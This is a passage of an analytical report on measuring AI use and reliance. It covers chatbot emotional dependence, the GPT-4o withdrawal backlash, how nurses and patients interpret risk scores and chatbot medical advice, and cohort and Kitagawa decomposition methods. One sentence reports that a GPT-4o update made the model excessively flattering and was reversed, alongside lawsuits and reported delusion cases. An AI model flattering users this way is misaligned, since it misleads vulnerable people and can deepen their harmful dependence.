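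Phang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by combining surveys with automated classification of real conversations. They followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most rarely or never showed a given emotional sign, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' rates held steady or fell, while a small group's rose. An average across all users would hide that group, so a provider looking for dependence should follow the heaviest users individually and report how many are getting worse.

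### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, supplied a comparison that the 2025 trial lacked. They blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group. This is a small effect, about enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, but general well-being and mood did not change significantly.

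Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so companionship can't easily explain the result. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Monitoring only for affectionate messages would miss this displacement.

The benefit was greater for people who had held an account longer, but not for those who had used AI for more minutes a day. The second finding makes it more likely that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the 2025 trial came partly from lonely people using chatbots more. Zhao and colleagues also relied on self-report, and participants knew how long they had gone without AI, so some may have expected to feel more sociable. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, but by then only 66% of the one-day group and 76% of the two-week group answered the survey.

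Regular use doesn't necessarily become a habit, either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 14 of 65 chatbot users said they continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 people who played word games. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and average results are weak evidence about the small minority who become attached.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

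OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger withdrawal test. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Thousands of users protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Altman wrote that attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

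OpenAI had some warning from a survey that Phang and colleagues ran in November 2024. Users reported being sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and the heaviest users reported slightly more distress than others. But such a small average difference gave little indication of what a few people would feel.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. Distress when a model is withdrawn therefore doesn't prove emotional dependence, since a designer whose workflow breaks overnight also has reason to be upset. The posts came from only 381 accounts that had joined a protest, so the 27% can't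 be generalised to all ChatGPT users.

GPT-4o's return was temporary. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how such changes became part of the dispute while GPT-4o was still available. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

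In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put that share at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The real number may well have been higher, given that ChatGPT had at least 800 million weekly users. The share also leaves out free users who would have chosen GPT-4o if they could. Most importantly, it measures how many people used the model, not how much it mattered to them. Some tried to rebuild it through OpenAI's programming interface, where it remained available, and more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026).

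OpenAI also had reasons to retire the model. It had already reversed an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it faced wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model. The Decoder reported that a victims' support group had collected roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Those cases deserve investigation, but they can't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so most cases would probably have involved it anyway.

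Similar reactions have followed changes to other products. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 occasions when companies changed or shut down chatbots that people used for companionship. Posts in the products' Reddit communities immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language. Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the events, because apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, they included only changes that had provoked a documented backlash. The comparison between events is more informative, and it found that reactions tended to be worse when a change cut off more of what sustained the relationship and when the company gave users less help with the transition.

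### Break reminders, changed replies and referral

By October 2025, OpenAI had introduced break reminders in long sessions, retrained its default model to respond differently to distress and attachment, and made crisis hotlines easier to reach. It also sent sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. A user who tells ChatGPT that they prefer it to real people should now get a friendly reply that encourages them to spend time with others.

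The evidence that the replies changed is fairly strong. OpenAI estimates that, in real traffic, the new model's replies fall short of its guidelines on emotional reliance about 80% less often than those of the 15 August version of GPT-5. In difult test conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of judgements across the mental health topics, so what counts as a good reply is partly a matter of opinion.

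None of these figures measure whether users are better off. A person who gets a kind suggestion to call a friend may call one, ignore the suggestion, or move to a chatbot that doesn't make such suggestions. If they move, OpenAI's figures for attachment would improve while the person's situation stayed the same or got worse. Thumbs-up ratings aren't a reliable measure of whether users are better off either, since people rated the conversations with potential for distortion highly.

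OpenAI gave no results for its break reminders when it announced them, although some laws on companion chatbots now require such reminders. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues had encouraging results for two-week breaks, but a message that someone can dismiss in a second is a far weaker treatment. OpenAI could test the reminders by showing them to a random half of consenting heavy users, then comparing the two groups' use, sleep and loneliness after three months. Shorter sessions alone would be poor evidence of success, since people might open a new chat.

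Referral is harder to evaluate because OpenAI can see from ChatGPT's logs that it displayed a hotline number, but not whether the user called or whether the call helped. In February 2026, OpenAI said that parents could already receive safety alerts about their teenagers, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to be notified if the adult seemed to need support. A contact who gets such a message can check on the person, and could later tell OpenAI whether the alert was justified. But a false alarm reveals something private to a friend or parent, and users who fear that may stop mentioning their problems. The number of worrying messages would then fall even if users felt no better.

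When a company withdraws a product that people are attached to, advance notice may soften the loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. OpenAI removed GPT-4o with almost no notice in 2025, then gave about two weeks' notice before removing it again in 2026. Nobody has published a comparison of users' distress after the two removals, and one would be hard to interpret because many of the people most attached to GPT-4o had already lost it once by February 2026.

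## Finding out how users interpret what the AI tells them

Three nurses see a risk score of 80 and click "call doctor". The usage log contains three identical entries, but each nurse interprets the score differently. The first takes it as a hint and calls because the patient also looks pale. The second takes it to mean an 80% chance that the patient will get worse. The third believes that hospital policy requires a call for any score over 60.

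If the patient looked well, the first nurse would probably not call, but the third still would. Someone who knew only what the nurses had clicked couldn't predict this difference, so a monitor has to find out how each nurse interprets the score.

### When "high risk" comes to mean "certain"

Suppose the software shows "high risk" beside any score over 60, and 20% of patients with that label get worse within a day. Staff learn this figure in training. Two years later, the model and the label haven't changed, but some of those staff have left and others have forgotten the figure. Most staff now treat the label as near certainty, as if, say, 95% of these patients would get worse within a day.

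The misreading changes only some decisions. Suppose an action has a downside C whether or not the patient gets worse, and a benefit B only if the patient does. If p is the probability that the patient gets worse, the action is worth taking when pB > C, or p > C/B. Staff who believe this probability is 95% instead of 20% will therefore choose differently only where C/B lies between those two figures. The thresholds below are invented.

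| Action | Worth taking above | If staff believe 20% | If staff believe 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check pulse and blood pressure every hour | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Call a doctor to the bedside | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Postpone tomorrow's operation | 40% | No | Yes |
| Move the patient to intensive care | 50% | No | Yes |

Of every 100 patients with the label, the ward would now send 80 to intensive care even though they were never going to get worse. The log would show more transfers, but transfers also rise when patients are sicker or more beds are free. A measure of over-reliance wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the label was correct and the staff were right to accept it.

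Staff who think "high risk" means a patient is certain to get worse may also think that a patient without the label is safe. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the label, and 20 of them get worse along with 2% of the other 900, then 18 of the 38 patients who get worse never had the label. A nurse who skips evening checks on unlabeled patients would miss almost half of the cases.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

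Misunderstandings can arise when a user describes a problem to a chatbot, as well as when they interpret its answer. Andrew Bean, a doctoral student at Oxford, led a randomised trial of this with 1,298 members of the public, described in University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, using either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use.

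When the models were given the medical scenarios directly, they identified the condition 94.9% of the time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People who used search engines identified it over 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller for choosing the right next step, which matters more to a patient. The models were right about 56% of the time and their users about 44%.

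Bean's team found that participants often didn't know which details to give the chatbot, and that small differences in wording could change its advice. Two of them described the same case to GPT-4o, a bleed around the brain with headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got advice to seek help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room. Replies also mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

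Only the last two of these problems concern how users interpret the chatbot's replies. The models working alone received the whole scenario, whereas participants gave out details a few at a time, so part of the fall from 95% to 35% happened before the chatbot gave any useful advice. Comparing each chatbot's final reply with the participant's final answer would isolate the part due to misreading. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache knows how suddenly it started, but may be too frightened to read the chatbot's replies carefully.

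The trial used models from late 2024, but newer ones still leave much of the work to the user. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues gave three models four invented cases that began with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three first replies included a question about long-term illness, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. A patient who stopped reading after the first paragraphs could easily conclude that it was food poisoning. A short standing instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of runs with such early advice from 9 to 0. Each model ran each of the four cases only once, so the study shows that the problem still exists but not how common it is.

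### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

Users can understand an answer and still misjudge how likely it is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to each answer, which users normally don't see. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

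The study measured two gaps between people's confidence in the models' answers and the models' own confidence. The calibration gap concerns how far confidence departs from actual accuracy. People's estimates were much further off than the models', mostly because people were too confident on the multiple-choice questions. The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with about 59 to 60% for people and 50% for guessing.

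In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People were more confident in longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A provider that lengthened its chatbot's answers might therefore see users accept more of them, even if the answers were no more accurate.

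The amount of overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured probably doesn't apply to everyday use. They deliberately chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The effect of length is more convincing because the researchers varied length while balancing the questions.

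People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", and matching such phrases to the model's internal confidence also narrowed both gaps. The researchers simulated this matching by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence, so they didn't test a chatbot that does it consistently. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. Phrases such as "somewhat sure" are also imprecise, like "high risk", and their meaning could drift in the same way.

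### Asking staff and watching them work

A hospital could adapt the same method by showing nurses a saved screen and asking, "Of 100 patients with this label, how many will get worse within a day?" It could then ask what they would do next, since a nurse who remembers the figure from training may still act as if it were 95. These questions are inexpensive and give the hospital numbers to compare over time, but they only detect misreadings that someone thought to ask about.

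Interviews and observation can uncover the others. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation plans for cancer patients at a North American hospital group with five sites. The 42 participants, mostly doctors, physicists and planning specialists, took part in 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

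The system did well on the usual measures. Planning was 15% faster, the plans improved and staff reported more confidence. After a few months, though, some staff began to say things like "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." They seem to have started treating the AI's plans as the default, although the plans were supposed to be drafts for review.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that manual skills had declined, but their evidence is largely what staff said about themselves. During the year, they added a display of who had changed each plan and why, because staff wanted help judging the AI's suggestions, so later interviews concerned a different interface. The study is better evidence that staff accepted some suggestions they no longer understood than that their manual skills had declined.

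This kind of work takes time and trust. Many staff saw AI as a threat to their jobs, and the researchers spent months helping with AI projects before staff would take part. To limit surveillance, only clinicians could see the new display's records, and the hospital kept them separate from performance data.

Diaries can record how people use AI in situations that researchers can't observe. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients in China kept diaries about using chatbots throughout their medical care. Some used the chatbots to prepare for appointments, and one described getting advice on how to steer a doctor towards a more definite answer. But keeping a diary makes people reflect on their habits, so diarists may become more careful than other users.

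### Linking survey answers to usage data

Surveys can reach thousands of people, compared with dozens for interviews. Linking each person's answers to their usage lets a provider compare what people believe about a system with how they use it. Anthropic does this with its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026. The linked sample has about 9,700 Claude users. For each user, Anthropic drew up to 20 random sessions from mid-May to early June, using methods meant to protect privacy.

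Most respondents said AI had improved the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work, and 68% said they learned more with it. Almost six in ten expected that AI could do a larger share of their tasks within a year. Respondents who more often handed Claude whole tasks thought AI could do more of their job, and were more optimistic about their pay and job security. They reported learning about as much as everyone else, though Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people feel they are learning.

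Anthropic raises two possible explanations for the link between delegation and belief. People may learn what Claude can do by handing it tasks, or they may hand it tasks because they already think it capable. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic could survey the same people again to see whether their beliefs or their delegation changed first.

The sample was also far from typical. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Women delegated less than men in similar occupations, so the results may overstate how much people in general delegate. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which made the usage figures more reliable but removed people who had tried Claude, found it disappointing and mostly stopped using it.

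The survey covers AI's abilities and effects on work, but not how users interpret particular answers. Anthropic could fairly easily add questions about this. It might show respondents a typical reply, ask how likely the reply is to be correct, and check whether those who overestimate that likelihood also delegate more.

### Showing users how a chatbot is changing

Users could also get more information to interpret. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display of how a chatbot's traits shift during a conversation. A chatbot's behaviour can change as the conversation grows, even though its weights stay fixed. Before each reply, software used the network's internal activity to score six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy.

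In the experiment, 246 participants each held two ten-minute chats and rated the chatbot's traits before and after each one. Nobody saw the display in the first chat. In the second, a random third saw a live version, a third saw a fixed picture based only on the chatbot's instructions, and the rest saw neither. Either display brought ratings modestly closer to the software's scores, by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the live version improved on the fixed one by a similarly modest 0.32.

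People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, although the increase was only just statistically significant, and their ratings remained inaccurate. In the first chat, participants' ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. Using a system for longer may therefore make people feel that they understand it without improving their understanding.

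It is less clear whether the display improved participants' judgement of the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers graded participants' ratings against the same scores shown on the display, so people who saw it had a large advantage. One participant ignored the display and rated the chatbot as extremely empathetic after reading its replies, although its internal score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as an error, but the replies may well have been kind. The team had checked the scores against instructions written to produce each trait, which doesn't establish that the scores are more accurate than a careful reader's judgement of a reply. The study also used only one small model, and ten minutes is too short to reveal slow changes in interpretation.

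### Following the same users over time

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they gain experience of the tool, although Wang and Baiocchi cite much other research showing that it does. For example, an algorithm's early mistakes can make people rely less on its later advice, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they interpret the advice differently.

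Other studies have tracked people's general impressions of AI. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected 12,000 metaphors for AI over 12 months and found that they became 41% warmer but implied 8% less competence. Neither result shows whether people had changed their minds about what a given answer meant. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines "cognitive drift" as gradual changes in things like interpretive frames and the confidence people need before they act, but doesn't measure it. NIST's workshops raised the same gap. There seems to be no published study that shows the same users the same outputs over many months and asks them what the outputs mean.

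Long studies are hard to run because researchers must recruit people, keep them enrolled, fix bugs along the way and choose what to measure (*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, 2025). A minimal study of how users interpret an AI's output could avoid most of these problems, because it needs only saved screens and a short questionnaire.

A hospital could recruit 100 nurses and show them the same 12 screens every three months for a year. For each screen, it would ask how many of 100 patients like the one shown will get worse within a day, what the nurse would do next, and what they would check first. The hospital would not reveal the right answers between rounds. At 15 minutes a round, the five rounds would take 125 hours of staff time. If 80 nurses finished, and individual changes in their estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change would be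 accurate to within about 4 points, which is enough to detect a drift from 20% to 30%.

Two checks would make the result much more convincing. Asking nurses the same question repeatedly might prompt them to look up the true figure, so the hospital should question some equally experienced colleagues for the first time at the end of the year. It should also recalculate how many "high risk" patients get worse, because a higher estimate would be correct if the risk had risen.

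If some wards didn't have the software yet, the hospital could randomise when each nurse started using it. This borrows from a design by Wang and Baiocchi, who define the habituation effect at time t as

Δₜ = average of [Yₜ(help with every decision up to t) − Yₜ(help for the first time at t)],

where Y is the outcome of interest. They have outcomes such as patients' health in mind, but Y could equally be a nurse's estimate for the "high risk" screen. Comparing nurses who had used the score for a year with nurses who had just started would separate the effect of experience from anything else that changed in the hospital that year.

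Nurses may still act differently at 2 a.m. than their written answers in a quiet room suggest. If the nurses consent, the hospital could link their answers to the log and check whether those whose estimates had risen were also sending more patients to intensive care.

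## Separating a new mix of users from a change in behaviour

The hospital's questionnaire would follow the same nurses for a year, so a higher average estimate would mean that some of them changed their minds. But most published figures on AI use compare the people who used a product in one month with the people who used it in another. These figures can change even if nobody behaves differently, just as Kentucky's release rate could change because the police arrested different people.

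Suppose a chatbot provider asks a random sample of users each year whether they checked the last answer they acted on. The share who didn't, the unchecked-use rate, falls both among people who use the chatbot for work and among people who use it for personal matters. The overall rate still rises from 14% to 18.5%, which could make it seem that users are getting careless.

| | Share of users | Unchecked-use rate | Mix effect (points) | Behaviour effect (points) |
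|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work users | 80% → 50% | 10% → 9% | −0.30 × 9.5 = −2.85 | 0.65 × −1 = −0.65 |
| Personal users | 20% → 50% | 30% → 28% | +0.30 × 29 = +8.70 | 0.35 × −2 = −0.70 |
| All users | 100% | 14% → 18.5% | +5.85 | −1.35 |

The total rose because personal users, who check less, grew from a fifth of all users to half. The last two columns split the rise of 4.5 points into two parts:

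- Mix effect = sum over groups of (change in share × average rate)
- Behaviour effect = sum over groups of (average share × change in rate)

"Average" here means the midpoint between the first-year and second-year values. The new mix of users added 5.85 points, and better checking within the groups took away 1.35.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published this method in 1955. Demographers use it to estimate, for example, how much of the gap between two places' death rates comes from one having older residents. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that it is a special case of a regression method that economists use to study wage gaps. They also note that Kitagawa's version needs only each group's share and rate, not individual records. Outsiders could therefore apply it to totals like those Clio produces, if the company published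 the same groups each time.

If the provider used the first year's rates and shares instead of midpoints, the mix effect would be +6 and the behaviour effect −1.2, with −0.3 left over because the shares and rates changed together. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, with this remainder as a separate term. The remainder is small here, but it can be large when both the mix and the rates change a lot.

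The provider could also reweight the second year's results to the first year's mix. With 80% work users and 20% personal users, the new rates would give an overall rate of 12.8%, down from 14%. This is a fairer figure than 18.5% for judging whether people have become careless. The 18.5% still matters because it is the share of actual users who acted on an answer without checking it. The provider should probably concentrate on why personal users check so little, since there are now many more of them.

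### Why personal use of Claude grew

*Learning curves*, the March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), described a real shift in the mix. It compared a week of conversations in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, while personal use grew from 35% to 42%. Someone who saw only these shares might conclude that students were giving up on Claude.

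School holidays explain part of the fall in coursework. It dropped by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points where term was under way. If the holiday countries would otherwise have had the same 5-point drop, holidays account for only about 2 points of the overall 7-point drop.

New users could account for much of the rest, even if students did as much coursework as before. Suppose 19 of 100 conversations are coursework, and newcomers add 58 about other things. Coursework is then 19 of 158, or 12%. Anthropic says sign-ups increased from around February and brought in more casual users, many of them during its Super Bowl advertising campaign, which overlapped with the sample. The tasks whose users had joined most recently included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. Some of the sports questions may have had more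 to do with the Super Bowl than with who had joined.

Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts with its API traffic. A programmer who made this switch might write as much code with Claude as before, but in data from Claude.ai alone, personal questions would become a larger share of that programmer's conversations.

New sign-ups may not explain all of the rise in personal use. In February, people who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal use, compared with 44% for the newest users. But 38% is still higher than the 35% for all users in November. If long-standing users also had a lower personal share than newer users in November, their share must have risen since then. That could be because they moved their coding elsewhere or took a break from coursework. Anthropic didn't publish how much of the overall rise came from a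 change in the mix of users and how much from a change in behaviour.

Comparing two short samples also makes it easy to mistake a weekly or seasonal difference for a trend. In data from later in 2026, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic has replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling. Once it has two years of data, it can compare each month with the same month a year earlier, which should remove most of the effect of holidays but not the effect of an advertising campaign.

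Breaking usage down by group can sometimes show that a change in mix is an unlikely explanation. In *Economic primitives*, the January edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) tracked "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. Their share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. This fall occurred broadly across occupational categories, so a different mix of occupations is unlikely to be the main cause. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged people to work more collaboratively. But newcomers with different habits could have joined in every category, so the evidence doesn't show whether anyone changed their behaviour.

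Anthropic has since published a split of the difference between products instead of between dates. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and a third came from people asking for different kinds of output. Anthropic could publish the same calculation for each new edition of the Index, and readers would learn much more from it than from the totals.

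### Whether users improve with experience

*Learning curves* also compared users by tenure, the time since they signed up. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The longer-tenured users might have been bringing easier tasks, so Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow tasks, such as valuing a company. The gap shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use.

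The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* interpreted the data to mean that people's results improve the longer they use Claude. Anthropic was more cautious, calling the result consistent with learning by doing but acknowledging that early adopters may differ from later users and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

The controls don't remove either problem. An early adopter who works as a programmer may write a clearer request about valuing a company than someone who joined after seeing an advertisement, and may have written equally clear requests on their first day. Comparing people within the same task doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from the person, not the task.

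Departures can create a gap of the same size, an effect called survivorship, even if each group of new users starts out alike on average. Suppose 100 people join and have equally many conversations. Half succeed 75% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, so the average is 65%, and nobody improves. Within six months, 8 of the stronger users and 32 of the weaker ones leave. The remaining 42 stronger and 18 weaker users succeed 69% of the time, 4 points more than a new group of 100 would. Either problem could also explain why experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand.

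### Following the same users

A provider can avoid confusing early adopters with experienced users by comparing each person with their own earlier behaviour. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) did this for 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. It excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so most of these users were probably new.

Overall use of Copilot changed considerably in those six months. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less: over a typical user's time on Copilot, sentences grew 6 to 10% longer and the share of completed tasks rose by 0 to 2%, about a third as much as across all users. Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people by when they had joined and found that those who joined later already behaved differently.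 They concluded that new users had caused most of the overall trend.

People who went on to use Copilot on 26 or more days wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than lighter users even in their early conversations. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. If heavy users are also more likely to stay, comparing users by tenure would make these initial differences look like learning.

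These results make it more likely that much of Claude's 4-point gap existed when people signed up, but they don't rule out learning. Hicke and Tomlinson's measure of completed tasks was weak. When the two labelled the same conversations by hand, they agreed on only 62%. The model's labels also partly reflected whether the user had a definite task, so a conversation that consisted of "Hi" often counted as incomplete. If Claude judges success in a similar way, newcomers who are just trying it out would lower their group's score. The Copilot averages could also hide improvement in some people and decline in others, and the study didn't measure whether anyone checked the answers.

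*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people practise on an online platform. It followed 1,712 users who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They didn't move towards the style of practice the study associates with AI, while people who joined after AI became widely available arrived with different habits. But Yu and colleagues followed 400 reviewers of AI-written code and found that they approved more of it as they gained experience, so a provider can't assume that every trend comes from newcomers.

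Following people also requires a reliable way to recognise them. Microsoft could use account logins and cookies. For the public WildChat conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each scrambled internet address as a person, so someone who used the chatbot at home and at work might count as two users. Better identification means keeping more information about each person, which reduces their privacy. A provider could limit this loss of privacy by storing a few monthly scores for each account and deleting the conversations.

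### Sign-up cohorts and people who leave

Even without individual histories, a provider can group users by when they joined. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) did this for the discussion site Reddit. The average comment became 20% shorter between 2007 and 2014, but people who had joined in 2008 wrote comments 16% longer in 2014 than in their first year, and those who had joined in 2011 wrote comments 10% longer. The overall average fell because later cohorts were much larger and tended to write less, a change that could be mistaken for declining effort. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which every group moves one way and the total moves the other.

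Barbosa and colleagues also found that the average number of posts per active user rose with time on Reddit, even within a single cohort, because the quieter users left. When the researchers divided each cohort by how long its members stayed, those who left early had posted less from the beginning, and those who stayed didn't post more over time. Comments also grew longer, but this happened even among people who had stayed equally long, so departures couldn't explain it.

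Anthropic could run the same check on its tenure result by taking everyone who joined in a given month and comparing the first-month success of those who stayed with that of those who later left. If the people who stayed were already 4 points ahead of that month's average, learning would not be needed to explain the gap. If they started level and pulled ahead later, the case for learning would be much stronger.

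Comparing cohorts can also reveal causes that affect all of them at once. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Its text output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Use accelerated in early 2026 in every cohort, regardless of when the firms had joined. Growing experience would probably affect cohorts at different times, so a common cause, such as a better model or a new feature, is more likely.

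The fourfold growth doesn't show that individual workers used ChatGPT four times as much. The set of firms was fixed, but those firms may have given accounts to more of their staff. Longer answers would also increase the amount of text, even if nobody asked more questions.

The effects of experience and date are harder to separate when change is gradual. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says that cohorts of users become more active over time because models improve and people discover new uses. Model improvement depends on the date and discovery depends on experience, but every month that passes also adds a month to each cohort's experience. If every cohort's success rate rises by 1 point a month, cohort data can't show whether people are learning or the model is getting better.

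Comparing people with different tenure on the same date doesn't solve this, because they also joined at different times and may be different kinds of people. In general,

date = sign-up date + tenure,

so a steady trend in any one of the three can look like a combination of trends in the other two. Sudden changes are more informative. A new model reaches all cohorts on the same day, whereas a habit that forms in the third month appears on a different date in each cohort. Randomising when people start, as Wang and Baiocchi propose, would separate experience from the date most cleanly, though a company is unlikely to make customers wait for a product it could sell them today.

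### Changes hidden inside a group

The behaviour effect includes any change that the chosen groups don't capture. In the invented survey, the unchecked-use rate for personal users fell from 30% to 28%. Suppose that in the first year half of them asked about health, with a rate of 40%, and half about recipes, with a rate of 20%. If 40% asked about health and 60% about recipes in the second year, their combined rate would be 28% even if neither rate had changed. The fall would still appear in the calculation as better checking by personal users, because the provider hadn't recorded what they asked about.

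A behaviour effect is what remains after accounting for the recorded groups, so it isn't a direct measurement of anyone's behaviour. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, uses the regression version of the method and similarly notes that the unexplained part of a gap includes the effects of unobserved factors.

Choosing the right groups can be difficult. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes a case where people appeared to slow down during a session in the combined data, but sped up once sessions were grouped by length. Adding more groups helps up to a point, but small groups give unreliable rates and may have to be left out under privacy rules. New users have no rate for the earlier period, so the provider can compare them with the previous year's new users after the same number of weeks.

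Groups based on what people do can also cause the opposite error. If a nurse who used a chatbot only for work starts asking it for recipes, the nurse's behaviour has changed, but a calculation that sorts conversations into work and personal use will count this as a change in mix. Grouping people by something fixed, such as their sign-up date or their occupation when they joined, avoids this.

The chatbot provider could test whether personal users had really become more careful by surveying the same people in both years. It would need thousands of them. If one in five changed their answer, a survey of 4,000 personal users would measure the 2-point fall to within about 1.4 points either way. The survey would also miss anyone who had stopped using the chatbot by the second year.

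## Separating a changed model from a changed deployment

Surveying the same people in both years would rule out a change in who uses the chatbot, but it wouldn't show why those people changed. They may have become more careful on their own, or the chatbot may have started giving answers that made them want to check.

Suppose the hospital's log shows that in January nurses accepted 80% of the chat assistant's answers without opening the patient's chart, and that in June they accepted 88% this way. A change in any of nine layers could have caused the increase.

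| Layer | A change that could raise the figure |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The company that trains the model releases a more accurate version |
| Serving settings | The host lets the model reason for longer, and its answers improve |
| Filters | A new filter blocks risky questions, whose answers nurses used to check most |
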